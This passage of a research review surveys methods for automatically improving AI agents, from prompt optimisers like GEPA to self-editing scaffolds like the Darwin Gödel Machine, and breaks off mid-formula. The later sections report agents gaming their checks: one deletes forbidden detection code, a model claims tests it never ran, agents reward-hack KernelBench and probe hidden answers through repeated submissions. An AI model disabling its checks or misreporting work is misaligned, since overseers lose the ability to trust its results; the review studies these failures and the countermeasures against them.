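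### Whether prompts need tuning together

Tools such as TextGrad and DSPy can optimise all the prompts in a program together, which makes sense if the best wording of one depends on another. Suppose a better prompt for the first agent adds 2 points and a better prompt for the second adds 3. A developer can tune them separately if the two together add 5, but if they add 9, the extra 4 points come from an interaction that separate tuning could miss.

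Zhang and colleagues looked for interactions in programs where one agent passes its output to a second. They generated 10 prompts for each agent and ran all 100 pairs on 30 questions, for three tasks and two models. An analysis of variance splits each score into five parts (leaving out the overall average):

*Y*ᵢⱼₖ = *q*ₖ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼₖ

where *q*ₖ is the effect of the question, *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the separate effects of the two prompts, *c*ᵢⱼ is their interaction and *e*ᵢⱼₖ is noise. A ratio called *F* then compares the interaction with the noise. It should be close to 1 if the prompts don't interact, and larger if they do.

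The largest interaction, for Claude Haiku on short Python programs, made up 2.15% of the variation in scores. Noise alone can create apparent interactions, so the analysis divides each share by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways in which it can vary. The interaction has (10 − 1) × (10 − 1) = 81 and the noise has 2,871. The noise made up 77.4% of the variation, so

*F* = (2.15 / 81) / (77.4 / 2,871) ≈ 0.98

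which gives no sign of a real interaction. *F* was below 1 in all six experiments. Choosing the best pair jointly gained at most 3.3 points over choosing each prompt separately, and part of that is the luck of picking the highest of 100 scores.

The experiments covered only two-agent programs without loops, run on two modest models. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger interactions when agents share a database, exchange structured data or send work back to each other, as many working agents do.

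### Three kinds of headroom

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested four families of optimiser, including GEPA, mainly on the reasoning model Qwen3.8-Flash. None produced a significant gain on that model. On a financial-analysis task, GEPA raised the score by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated runs of the same prompt on the same day varied by about ±0.007.

Yang and Li explain such results by dividing headroom, the gap between the current score and the best reachable one, into three kinds. The first is missing knowledge. On hard problems from Humanity's Last Exam, each of the six conditions they compared, with and without optimisation, got only 2 or 3 of 30 test problems right. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, GEPA ran for 28 rounds and accepted no new prompts.

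A prompt can supply knowledge if the optimiser has access to it, as GEPA did when it drew on chip manuals to write code for an AMD processor. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for scientific programming, similarly reports that GEPA's heavy setting helped Gemini 3 Pro once its prompts included specialised knowledge of the field, while the light and medium settings brought no consistent gain.

The second kind is output length. When Yang and Li limited replies to 150 tokens, the model's score fell to 0.15 and no optimiser raised it, because the model ran out of tokens.

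The third kind is format, which a better prompt can often fix. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K. A model correctly answered 91, but its final sentence also contained 10. The scoring program took the last number as the answer and marked the response wrong. The optimised prompt added an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end, and the model's response to the same problem was then marked correct.

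By default, Yang and Li used 5 examples to develop a prompt, 8 to choose between prompts and 20 for the final test, whereas Agrawal and colleagues used 300 validation tasks for HotpotQA alone. Yang and Li's failure to find a gain is therefore weak evidence about what a full GEPA run could do. On some tests, though, no optimiser could have raised the score, because the model already solved all 60 problems from two years of the AIME mathematics contest.

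### A prompt that included the scoring rubric

GEPA did help GPT-6 on the same financial task, raising its score from .7039 with the unoptimised prompt to .8914. That is a gain of .1875, but Yang and Li report .14, which matches a second run of GEPA's prompt that scored .8441.

Part of the gain came from the scoring rubric. GEPA's feedback included a separate score for each part of the rubric, and the model used it to reconstruct some of the rules. The new prompt required a particular form of summary and certain named metrics, and warned that violations would score zero. Without these requirements and the warning, the prompt scored .8092, so Yang and Li attribute about .035 of the gain to the rubric and the remaining .105 to better instructions for the task.

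This division is very uncertain, because the two runs of the full prompt differed by .047, more than the whole effect attributed to the rubric. Whether copying a rubric counts as cheating is also debatable. If users want summaries in that form, the prompt merely states a requirement that the original left out. Copying is harmful when the rubric rewards something that users don't want.

An attacker could exploit the same dependence on feedback. Researchers reported at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, that corrupted feedback can steer an optimiser towards unsafe prompts.

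### What plain sampling achieves

GEPA writes prompts by analysing failures, but it also tries many prompts and keeps the best. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested how much this search achieves without the failure analysis, using a method close to APE. In each round, a model writes a new prompt from a few random training examples, without seeing the errors that earlier prompts made. A program then scores the new prompt on a validation set, and the prompt replaces the current best if it scores higher.

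With GPT-4.1 Mini, this method matched GEPA's average:

| Test | Unoptimised | GEPA | Generate and select | GEPA's rollouts | Generate-and-select rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1% | 65.0% | 59.0% | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 48.1% | 49.8% | 51.5% | 3,593 | 620 |
| HoVer | 40.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.8% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 1,839 | 320 |
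| LiveBench-Math | 55.8% | 64.2% | 59.5% | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 50.2% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The tie depends on HoVer, where plain sampling needed as many rollouts as GEPA. With only 620 rollouts, it scored 45.7%. On the other five tests, it came within a point of GEPA with about a fifth of the rollouts, averaging 62.4% with 700 while GEPA averaged 63.4% with 3,314. Its prompts were also much shorter. Its HotpotQA prompt had 591 tokens and GEPA's had 2,105, which makes every later run with GEPA's prompt more expensive.

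GEPA kept an advantage over the simple method on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math. Increasing the simple method's budget to 6,120 rollouts raised its HotpotQA score to 63.7%, still slightly below GEPA's. On LiveBench-Math, extra rollouts raised the validation score but lowered the test score. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Validation scores could also be far too high. Chen's winning prompt for IFBench scored 96.7% on the small validation set but only 51.5% on the test set. Giummarra and colleagues got a similar result with SkillOpt, a method that edits a written skill and keeps an edit only if the score rises. On HotpotQA, one edit raised the selection score from 62.0% to 77.6%, but the finished skill scored 3.2 points below the unoptimised prompt on new questions.

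### Chess puzzles and transfer between models

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used larger sets, with 559 puzzles for optimisation and 559 for testing. They ran six optimisers on eight models, three times each. A model solved a puzzle only if it found every move.

Of the 47 combinations that could be tested, 14 showed a significant gain, compared with the two or three expected by chance. All 14 came from four of the eight models. The largest gain was 7.57 points, from 26.30% to 33.87%, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with SIMBA, an optimiser that adds worked examples and rules drawn from successful and failed attempts. GEPA raised the average for six models, but never by much more than 2 points. No method improved GPT-5.6 Luna, and one that added worked examples lowered its score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

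The optimised prompts did not clearly improve play in actual games. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play up to ten moves at a time against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and found no significant change in the average quality of their moves.

When a prompt optimised for one model was used on another, the average score rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. The prompt optimised for Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves, raised the scores of all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any optimiser achieved by working on DeepSeek directly. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had given that model the largest gain, lowered the scores of five of the other seven.

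Developers therefore cannot count on prompts transferring between models as successfully as GEPA's did from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini. The tasks worth optimising can also change with the model. On HelpSteer2, all six methods helped Claude Haiku, but only one helped Amazon's Nova Lite when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment. On Feedback-Bench, one method helped Claude Haiku and four helped Nova Lite.

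### When the starting prompt is the problem

An optimiser can also miss an obvious fault in its starting prompt. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on GSM8K with a starting prompt from GEPA's own materials. The prompt required JSON output with the final answer before the working, so the model couldn't use the working to reach its answer.

Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 23.81% with this prompt. GEPA's revisions added instructions to work more carefully and check more, but never swapped the two fields, and the final prompt scored 13.50%. When the researchers swapped the fields by hand, the score rose to 85.59%, and GEPA then added only one more point. GEPA keeps the starting prompt as a candidate, so the fall to 13.50% means a worse prompt scored higher on the validation tasks.

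Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the model that analyses the failures, which looked for weak reasoning and in no round identified the order of the fields as a possible cause. Their own method, VISTA, gives that model a human-written list of common prompt faults and tests several possible explanations at once. Starting from the faulty prompt, VISTA reached 87.57% with the list but only 22.97% without it, so the repair depended on people suggesting where to look.

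Having the fields in the wrong order did less damage with a stronger model. Despite this same fault, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 38.67% to 44.00%.

*SPEAR* (2026) reports further cases in which GEPA missed a fault in the format. On three tasks, the starting prompt asked for a different answer format from the one the scoring program expected, and the average score was 0.8%. TextGrad raised it to 8.5%, GEPA to 29.3%, and SPEAR's own optimiser, an agent that can run code, to 97.3%. Fixing the format can therefore raise scores greatly, but a reflective optimiser may achieve only part of that gain.

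*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a still larger drop on a set of hard arithmetic problems. With 30 training examples, GEPA lowered GPT-4o Mini's score from 62.4% to 34.0%, while a fixed prompt to reason step by step scored 70.0%. Singh used a re-implementation of GEPA and only 50 test problems, so the size of the drop may be weak evidence of how the original software performs.

### Why GEPA's own results look better

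GEPA's published gains hold up on the tasks and models that Agrawal and colleagues chose. In Chen's runs on the same six tests, GEPA raised the average by 10.9 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 11.4 for Qwen3 8B, compared with the original gains of 12.2 and 9.7. Chen's result mainly challenges the explanation for these gains, since simply trying many prompts accounts for most of the improvement.

The coin-flip study tested six methods but not GEPA, so its results don't contradict these figures. It also used 20 training questions, while GEPA had 450 examples for HotpotQA. A developer with only 20 examples is closer to the coin-flip study's conditions.

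The tasks differ too, sometimes under the same name. These results all come from GEPA, but the scoring varies, so the figures are comparable only within a row:

| Test and model | Unoptimised | GEPA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with searches, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.0 | 69.0 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| HotpotQA with the pages supplied, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | Giummarra and colleagues |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | Giummarra and colleagues |
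| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | Giummarra and colleagues |
| Financial analysis, GPT-6 (second run) | 70.4 | 84.4 | Yang and Li |
| GSM8K, faulty starting prompt, Qwen3-4B | 23.8 | 13.5 | Liu and colleagues |
| GSM8K, repaired starting prompt, Qwen3-4B | 85.6 | 86.5 | Liu and colleagues |

In the original HotpotQA program, the model had to search for pages, and with GEPA's new prompt it wrote a better second query. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that already included the relevant ones, so there was no query to improve. GEPA kept the original one-line prompt for Qwen3.8-27B, so the two scores are identical.

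The gains on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, show that optimisation can still help reasoning models. Much of DeepSeek's improvement came from answer formatting. The new prompt specified exact values instead of decimals and a format for multiple-choice answers, so more correct solutions matched the expected form.

No type of edit seems to help on every type of task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed 2,095 comparisons of successive prompts from DSPy and tested 60 links between a type of edit and a type of task. Only two remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, both on tasks that involve following a sequence of steps. Instructions for the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of about 6 points, and irrelevant material with a loss of about 6. The study is observational,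 so other changes made at the same time could explain both results.

The size of a gain also depends on the prompt it is measured against. Many of these experiments start from a single-line prompt, which a competent developer would normally improve by hand. Giummarra and colleagues also tried a hand-written prompt. On MATH-500, it raised scores by 2.0 points with DeepSeek and 4.0 with Qwen, while GEPA raised them by 5.6 and 7.6. On HotpotQA, the hand-written prompt lowered both models' scores by more than 2 points compared with the single line.

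## Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A prompt optimiser might add "Run every test before finishing" to the delivery-date agent's instructions, but the model might still skip them. A method that can also edit the control code can stop the loop from ending while a test fails, so the result no longer depends on the model following an instruction. It can also replace a clumsy editing tool or change what the agent keeps from earlier steps. But code breaks more easily than prose, and one bad edit can stop the agent from running.

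### STOP and ADAS

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a seed improver, a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs. The improver then receives its own code as the program to improve. If *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model and *û* is a score, then

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The old improver appears twice because it edits its own text. The score *û* measures how well an improver improves other programs, on the assumption that an improver good at this will also be good at improving itself. The model could read the source code of *û*, and it made fewer substantial improvements when it got only an English description.

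*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024) used a model, called the "meta agent", to design whole agents. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new one and writes it as code. It reviews the design twice to make sure it is new, then tests it on validation tasks, with up to five attempts to fix errors. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) objects that this is not self-improvement, because the meta agent itself never changes. If an agent edits its own code instead, a gain in coding ability might also help it make the next edit.

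### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for language-model agents, since a new testing tool, for example, may help one model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark test and keeps a growing archive of agents, much as evolution maintains a varied population.

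Their system, the DGM, began with one simple coding agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a tool for shell commands and another that could view or overwrite whole files. Each new agent came from the same five steps:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
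4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a set of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The first step favours agents that score well but have few children. The chance of picking agent *i* is proportional to

*w*ᵢ = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α*ᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*ᵢ)

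where *α*ᵢ is the share of tasks it solved and *n*ᵢ is the number of its children that can edit code. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 × 0.2 = 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 × 1 = 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 × 1 = 0.047 | 11% |

B is the most likely choice, although A scores higher, because the search has already explored agents similar to A. C keeps a small chance of being chosen in case it contains a good idea that needs more work. In the main run, scores along the line of agents that led to the eventual winner twice fell below the parent's score before recovering.

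After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, while the starting agent solved 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and tested it with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
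| Always editing the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always editing the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive did the most damage, because every later version then inherits a bad edit.

These scores are somewhat too high because the agents were scored on the same tasks that guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% rather than 38.0%.

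One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing a single agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

The DGM's edits included a tool that replaces an exact piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. Hand-built coding agents already had similar features, and Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept the starting agent bare. The final SWE-bench scaffold also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the Polyglot scaffold added little more than a point for each of two Claude models. Better models have since made elaborate scaffolds less important on SWE-bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well even with Live-SWE-agent's bare starting scaffold.

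### A separate agent as the editor

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, to rewrite another model's scaffold. The agent uses ordinary command-line tools to search a folder containing the code, scores and traces of every earlier version. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. GEPA, by contrast, shows its model the traces of only three tasks at a time.

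Access to the traces greatly improved the scaffolds that the coding agent designed for text classification. The best version scored 56.7% when the agent had the full folder and 41.3% when it saw only earlier code and scores. Adding written summaries of the runs to the code and scores didn't help, with the best version scoring 38.7%. A summary can easily leave out the detail that explains a failure. On new test questions, the scaffold that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the playbook method, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt.

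The result on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, is less convincing. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new scaffold solved 76.4%, while Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-built scaffolds the search started from, solved 74.7%. The difference is only one or two tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. They checked the scaffold for task-specific text, but this check could only expose copied answers, not rule out luck. ForgeCode, another hand-built agent, has a reported score of 81.8%, though they could not reproduce that score from its public code.

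### The same model as the editor

In *Self-Harness*, the model that performs the tasks also edits the scaffold, so the method doesn't need a stronger model to supervise it. Each cycle starts by giving every failed run a label with three parts: what the verifier rejected, what kind of behaviour led to it, and how far that behaviour caused the failure. Runs with identical labels form a group. Two runs might both fail because a required file is missing, but in one the agent explored until its time ran out and in the other it deleted the file. These runs get different labels because they need different repairs.

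The model then proposes several edits, each limited to one pattern of failure. It also sees which behaviour already works and what it has tried before. Software tests each edited scaffold on the tasks that supplied the failures and on held-out tasks whose traces the model never sees. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of successes on the two sets, an edit passes only if

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0.

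An edit fails if it gains five successes on one set but loses one on the other. The edits that pass go into the next version together.

The researchers tested three open models on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues used. They left out tasks that depended on unstable websites or required images.

| Model | Tasks that supplied the failures | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
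| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

The edits differed between models. MiniMax's scaffold gained an instruction to create the required file early and a warning that appears after 50 tool messages. Qwen tended to repeat failed commands. On one task it wrote the required program, failed several times to edit it, and then deleted it. Its new scaffold responds to a tool error with a reminder to create the missing file, and on the same task the agent then rewrote the program and finished.

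The method used the held-out tasks to help decide which edits to keep, so the held-out figures are less independent than they look. They also correspond to only 21 tasks with two attempts each, so GLM-5's 14-point gain amounts to six more successes. An edit with no effect would match or beat the old score slightly more than half the time on each set, and would pass the full rule for keeping edits more than a quarter of the time. But luck can't explain the largest gain, GLM-5's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out tasks from AppWorld, a test that uses simulated everyday apps. All these gains are measured from a minimal scaffold, so they don't show that the method would improve a well-developed one.

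### AIDE² and two years of hand-tuning

Weco AI, a start-up, makes an agent called AIDE that improves programs by writing many versions and scoring them. In July 2026 the company announced AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites AIDE. *AIDE²* (2026), an article by the Tunisian software consultancy Noqta, describes the experiment. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could change AIDE's search method, prompts and safeguards. AIDE ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, so that Weco could afford more trials.

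Over eight days the outer agent made 100 attempts. About 90% failed to beat the best version so far, and seven set a new record. Weco compared the two strongest new versions with its production version of AIDE, which its staff had tuned by hand for two years. Under the same spending limits, both beat the hand-tuned version on three benchmarks that the search had not used, including one on weather forecasting.

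One of the two versions cut AIDE's prompts to a sixteenth of their length and used the savings to search more. It also used a rule like ProTeGi's to decide which group of related programs to work on next, and started a new branch when progress stopped. The rewritten code was harder to maintain than the hand-built version and contained parts that no longer did anything.

The new versions still engaged in reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving the intended result. KernelBench tests how well agents write faster programs for graphics chips, and an agent can score well with a false speed-up, such as code that finishes sooner because it skips some of the work. According to Noqta, the rate of reward hacking was 63% for the original AIDE, 42% for the hand-tuned version and 34% for one of the new ones.

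### Testing whether an agent improves at improving

A better task score doesn't show that an agent has become better at editing agents. Self-Harness's instruction to create files early helps with command-line tasks, but may do nothing for the quality of the next edit. To measure that quality, an experimenter can have the old and the new agent edit the same scaffolds with the same budget. If *G*(*A*) is the average gain that agent *A* produces under these conditions, recursive improvement from *A* to *A*′ requires

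*G*(*A*′) > *G*(*A*)

whatever their own task scores are.

The DGM experiment came close to this test. In one version, the starting agent made every edit, and the best SWE-bench score was 39.0%, compared with 50.0% in the full DGM. Only 32.5% of the agents produced in that version could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full DGM. This suggests that the evolved agents were better editors, which makes sense because changing an agent's code is a coding task. But the full run cost more than twice as much as the other version, and the SWE-bench scores appear to come from one run of each.

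Weco tested this more directly by using one of its improved agents in the outer loop. The search levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the final result was not significantly better. Weco therefore claims only what it calls Level 1, a sustained net gain over human work, and not Level 2, at which each agent would be a better improver than the last.

Skill∞ had clearer success with written procedures, since its revised meta-skill produced larger gains in the skills it was used to improve. That is one improvement in the ability to improve, whereas an accelerating process would need a series of them, each making the next easier. Neither Weco's test nor the DGM's measured whether such a series occurs.

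Some newer designs target an agent's ability to improve from the start. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole lineages, because an agent with an ordinary score may have excellent descendants. The DGM's archive and selection rule never change, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure for making changes.

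All of them still need a test that can distinguish a better agent from a worse one. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that progress slows or stops once a self-editing agent has learned everything a fixed test can detect. If two versions of the delivery-date agent pass every test, the tests can't show which is better, even if one would handle next month's bugs far more reliably.

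### How self-editing agents cheat their tests

An agent that can edit its own scaffold can sometimes disable the code that its score depends on. Zhang and colleagues found this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text after a long exchange. In one case, the model described six passing tests it had never run.

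To detect invented tool calls, the scaffold added markers to its record of every real call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. Agents could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks. One agent legitimately reached 1.67 after a series of edits that included removing invented tool results from the model's text. Another reached 2.0 after only two edits, but it had deleted the code that wrote the markers, which its instructions forbade it to change, so any further invented calls would go undetected.

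The checking code was hidden from the agents in this experiment, and Zhang and colleagues report that agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding the code therefore helped but did not fully prevent cheating, because the agent could still edit the part of the scaffold that contained the markers. In *Self-Harness*, the model can change only certain parts of the scaffold, which do not include the evaluator.

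An agent could also store answers to the benchmark in its own code, just as a prompt optimiser can copy a scoring rubric into a prompt. The DGM was vulnerable to this because the model that diagnosed failures could read the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no stored answers. Lee and colleagues argue that such cheating is easier to spot in code than in a model's weights, since a person reading the code can see a list of fixed answers.

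### Hidden scores and untouched tests

AIDE could see one score while it worked on a task, but the outer loop of AIDE² chose between versions of AIDE by a second, hidden score. A version that raised the visible score by cheating gained nothing if the trick failed on the hidden one. The outer agent also added safeguards against cheating without being told to, including a filter for suspiciously good results. Noqta credits the use of two scores for the fall in reward hacking from 63% to 34%. This is plausible, but only a second search without the hidden score could separate its effect from that of the other changes.

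Drawing on several such systems, the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 concludes in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026) that hidden tests and private scoring work better than prompts that forbid cheating. The DGM experiment fits that view, since the agent deleted the markers against an explicit instruction.

Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. In a Weco experiment presented at a conference (AI Engineer, 2026), an agent wrote programs to detect fraudulent payments. In a loose design, one function received both the training data and the data for checking the result, and information leaked between them. The researchers found 13 such leaks in the best programs from 18 runs. They found none in another 18 runs with a stricter design, which gave the learning step only the training data.

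Hiding the answers from an agent offers less protection if it can keep asking for its score, because each score reveals a little about the answers and an agent that submits often enough can work some of them out. Anthropic tested agents that carry out alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. It removed the answers from the sandbox and had the agents send predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. Unlimited submissions made cheating worse, and only a very strict cap, of around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, suppressed it.

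Held-out selection has a milder form of the same weakness, because every decision to keep or reject an edit depends on the held-out tasks. A final measurement needs tasks that played no part in the search. Zhang and colleagues made one by testing each evolved agent on the other's benchmark. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2% and almost as much as the agent that had evolved there. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% of the tasks compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

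## Whether the separate methods are merging

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote prompts, tools and control code in a single search, so it doesn't belong to any one of the four lines of work on improving agents. Many other systems from 2026 also mix them, and some researchers think the whole field is moving in one direction. That could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the methods share more of their technique, that they need less human input, or that they add up to accelerating self-improvement, in which each gain makes the next one larger.

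The overlap between the methods is easiest to see in how agents use written feedback. An error message from the delivery-date tests can help the agent correct its edit or lead to a new standing instruction. A developer can also collect failed and successful repairs and train the model on them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by when such feedback takes effect and treats the different uses as complementary stages in developing one agent.

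### A prompt optimiser that is itself an agent

In GEPA, fixed code decides which candidate to change, which of its prompts to rewrite and which tasks to test it on. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, gave most of these decisions to a ReAct agent. Their method, ReAPO, supplies the agent with tools for inspecting a program, editing its prompts, running it on training tasks, reading the scores and traces, and saving earlier versions. A written procedure, which is itself a kind of skill, describes what to do:

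1. Run the original program on all the training tasks.
2. Read the traces of up to 15 of the worst results and group the failures by type of mistake.
3. Work out which prompt caused each type of mistake and rewrite it, without copying answers from the tasks.
4. Run the new version on all the training tasks.
5. Keep the new version if it scores at least as well as the best one so far. Otherwise return to the best one, unless the drop looks like noise.

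The agent repeats steps 2 to 5, usually for five rounds, and the software returns the version with the highest training score. With *R* rounds and *N* training tasks, this takes at most (*R* + 1)*N* rollouts. HotpotQA has 150 training tasks, so five rounds of ReAPO take at most 900 rollouts, while GEPA used 6,871. Optimisation across GEPA's six tests cost $17.40 with ReAPO and $64.50 with GEPA when GPT-4.1 Mini both wrote and used the prompts.

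The scores in that comparison were close. The margins of error largely overlapped on five tests, and GEPA led on the sixth, PUPA, by 93.0% to 91.4%. Larger differences appeared with other models and on business tasks from UiPath, the software company where all the researchers work:

| Task and model | Original prompts | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.5-9B | 60.2% | 69.7% | 67.1% |
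| AIME-2025, Qwen3.5-9B | 63.0% | 60.7% | 72.0% |
| Scheduling meetings, GPT-5 | 44.0% | 70.0% | 85.9% |
| Product questions, GPT-5 | 83.7% | 73.3% | 92.6% |
| Insurance claims, GPT-5 | 57.3% | 90.3% | 80.2% |

On the business tasks, both methods had about the same number of rollouts, but GEPA had to use its training tasks for validation as well. This made it less able to filter out prompts that fit only the training tasks, which may help explain why GEPA made the product-questions agent worse. UiPath sells agent software, so a test by an outside group would be more convincing.

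ReAPO lost on insurance claims because an early revision mistakenly added an instruction to return answers as plain text instead of using the submission tool. As a result, some answers never reached the scoring program, and every later version inherited the instruction. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, so it can return to one without that instruction.

On HotpotQA, ReAPO's tools mattered much more for a weaker optimiser. When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the prompts, giving it only total scores, with no traces or results for individual tasks, lowered the score from 68.5% to 39.3%. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, the same restriction lowered the score only from 68.2% to 66.8%. Dumitrescu and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had already learned in training what such public tests require. GPT-5 did need the traces for scheduling meetings, which follows less familiar rules. Its prompts scored 71.1% with the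 traces and 36.1% without them, below the original prompts' 51.4%.

A shorter version of the written procedure, without the guidance on analysing errors and handling noise, also lowered the score on four of five tests, by 2.8 to 7.4 points. ReAPO therefore still depends on search rules that people designed, but these rules are now mostly written as instructions instead of code.

### Training reflection into the weights

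Developers have often trained models to do what once required a prompt. Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known example. SCoRe trained models to revise their answers, and *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to recover when its tools fail or a user corrects it.

They first collected 177,700 tool results, including 24,510 errors, from agents working on nine benchmarks. They also built 557 practice environments modelled on real MCP servers, each with 60 tasks, and replaced some of the tool results with errors of the kinds they had collected. Nine models attempted the tasks. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 rules for recovering from errors. For example, a rule might be to check whether a booking went through before repeating a request that timed out.

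Next, the researchers returned each failed attempt to the point just before its first mistake, added the matching rule to the prompt and had the model continue. If a verifier accepted the result, they saved the continuation as a training example but deleted the rule from its input, so the model learned to act as if it had read the rule. In other examples, the model restarted the task, or a simulated user pointed out the mistake.

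The last stage was reinforcement learning with some faulty tools. The model worked without the rules, but for every token it wrote, software also calculated how likely that token would have been with the relevant rules in the prompt. The difference is

Δ = log *p*(token | rules, history) − log *p*(token | history)

and the token's weight in this part of the training is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*Δ)), where *β* is a fixed setting. Suppose that *β* = 1. If the rules raise a token's probability from 20% to 60%, its weight is 0.75. If they lower it from 20% to 10%, its weight is 0.33. Training thus reinforces the choices that the rules support more strongly than the others.

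The model's average score on five tool-use benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 58.6. Reflexion, which leaves the weights unchanged, reached 44.7 with the same model. Much of the difference came from training in practice environments. Agent-World, an earlier method that trains in such environments without the recovery rules, scored 53.6, which suggests that the rules added about 5 of the 18 points. The trained model was still sensitive to tool errors, which cut its score on one benchmark of customer-service tasks from 62.1% to 38.4%.

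### A model that edits its own weights

Dong and colleagues used a training algorithm to change the weights, whereas Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model change its own weights by writing code. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could read and replace its weights in Python, inspect the numbers inside itself as it processed a text, and compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software blocked all ordinary training.

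In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, although 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its internal states on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and calculated the direction *u* in which they differed. It then changed two matrices in one layer by the rule

*W* ← *W* − 0.05 *uu*ᵀ*W*

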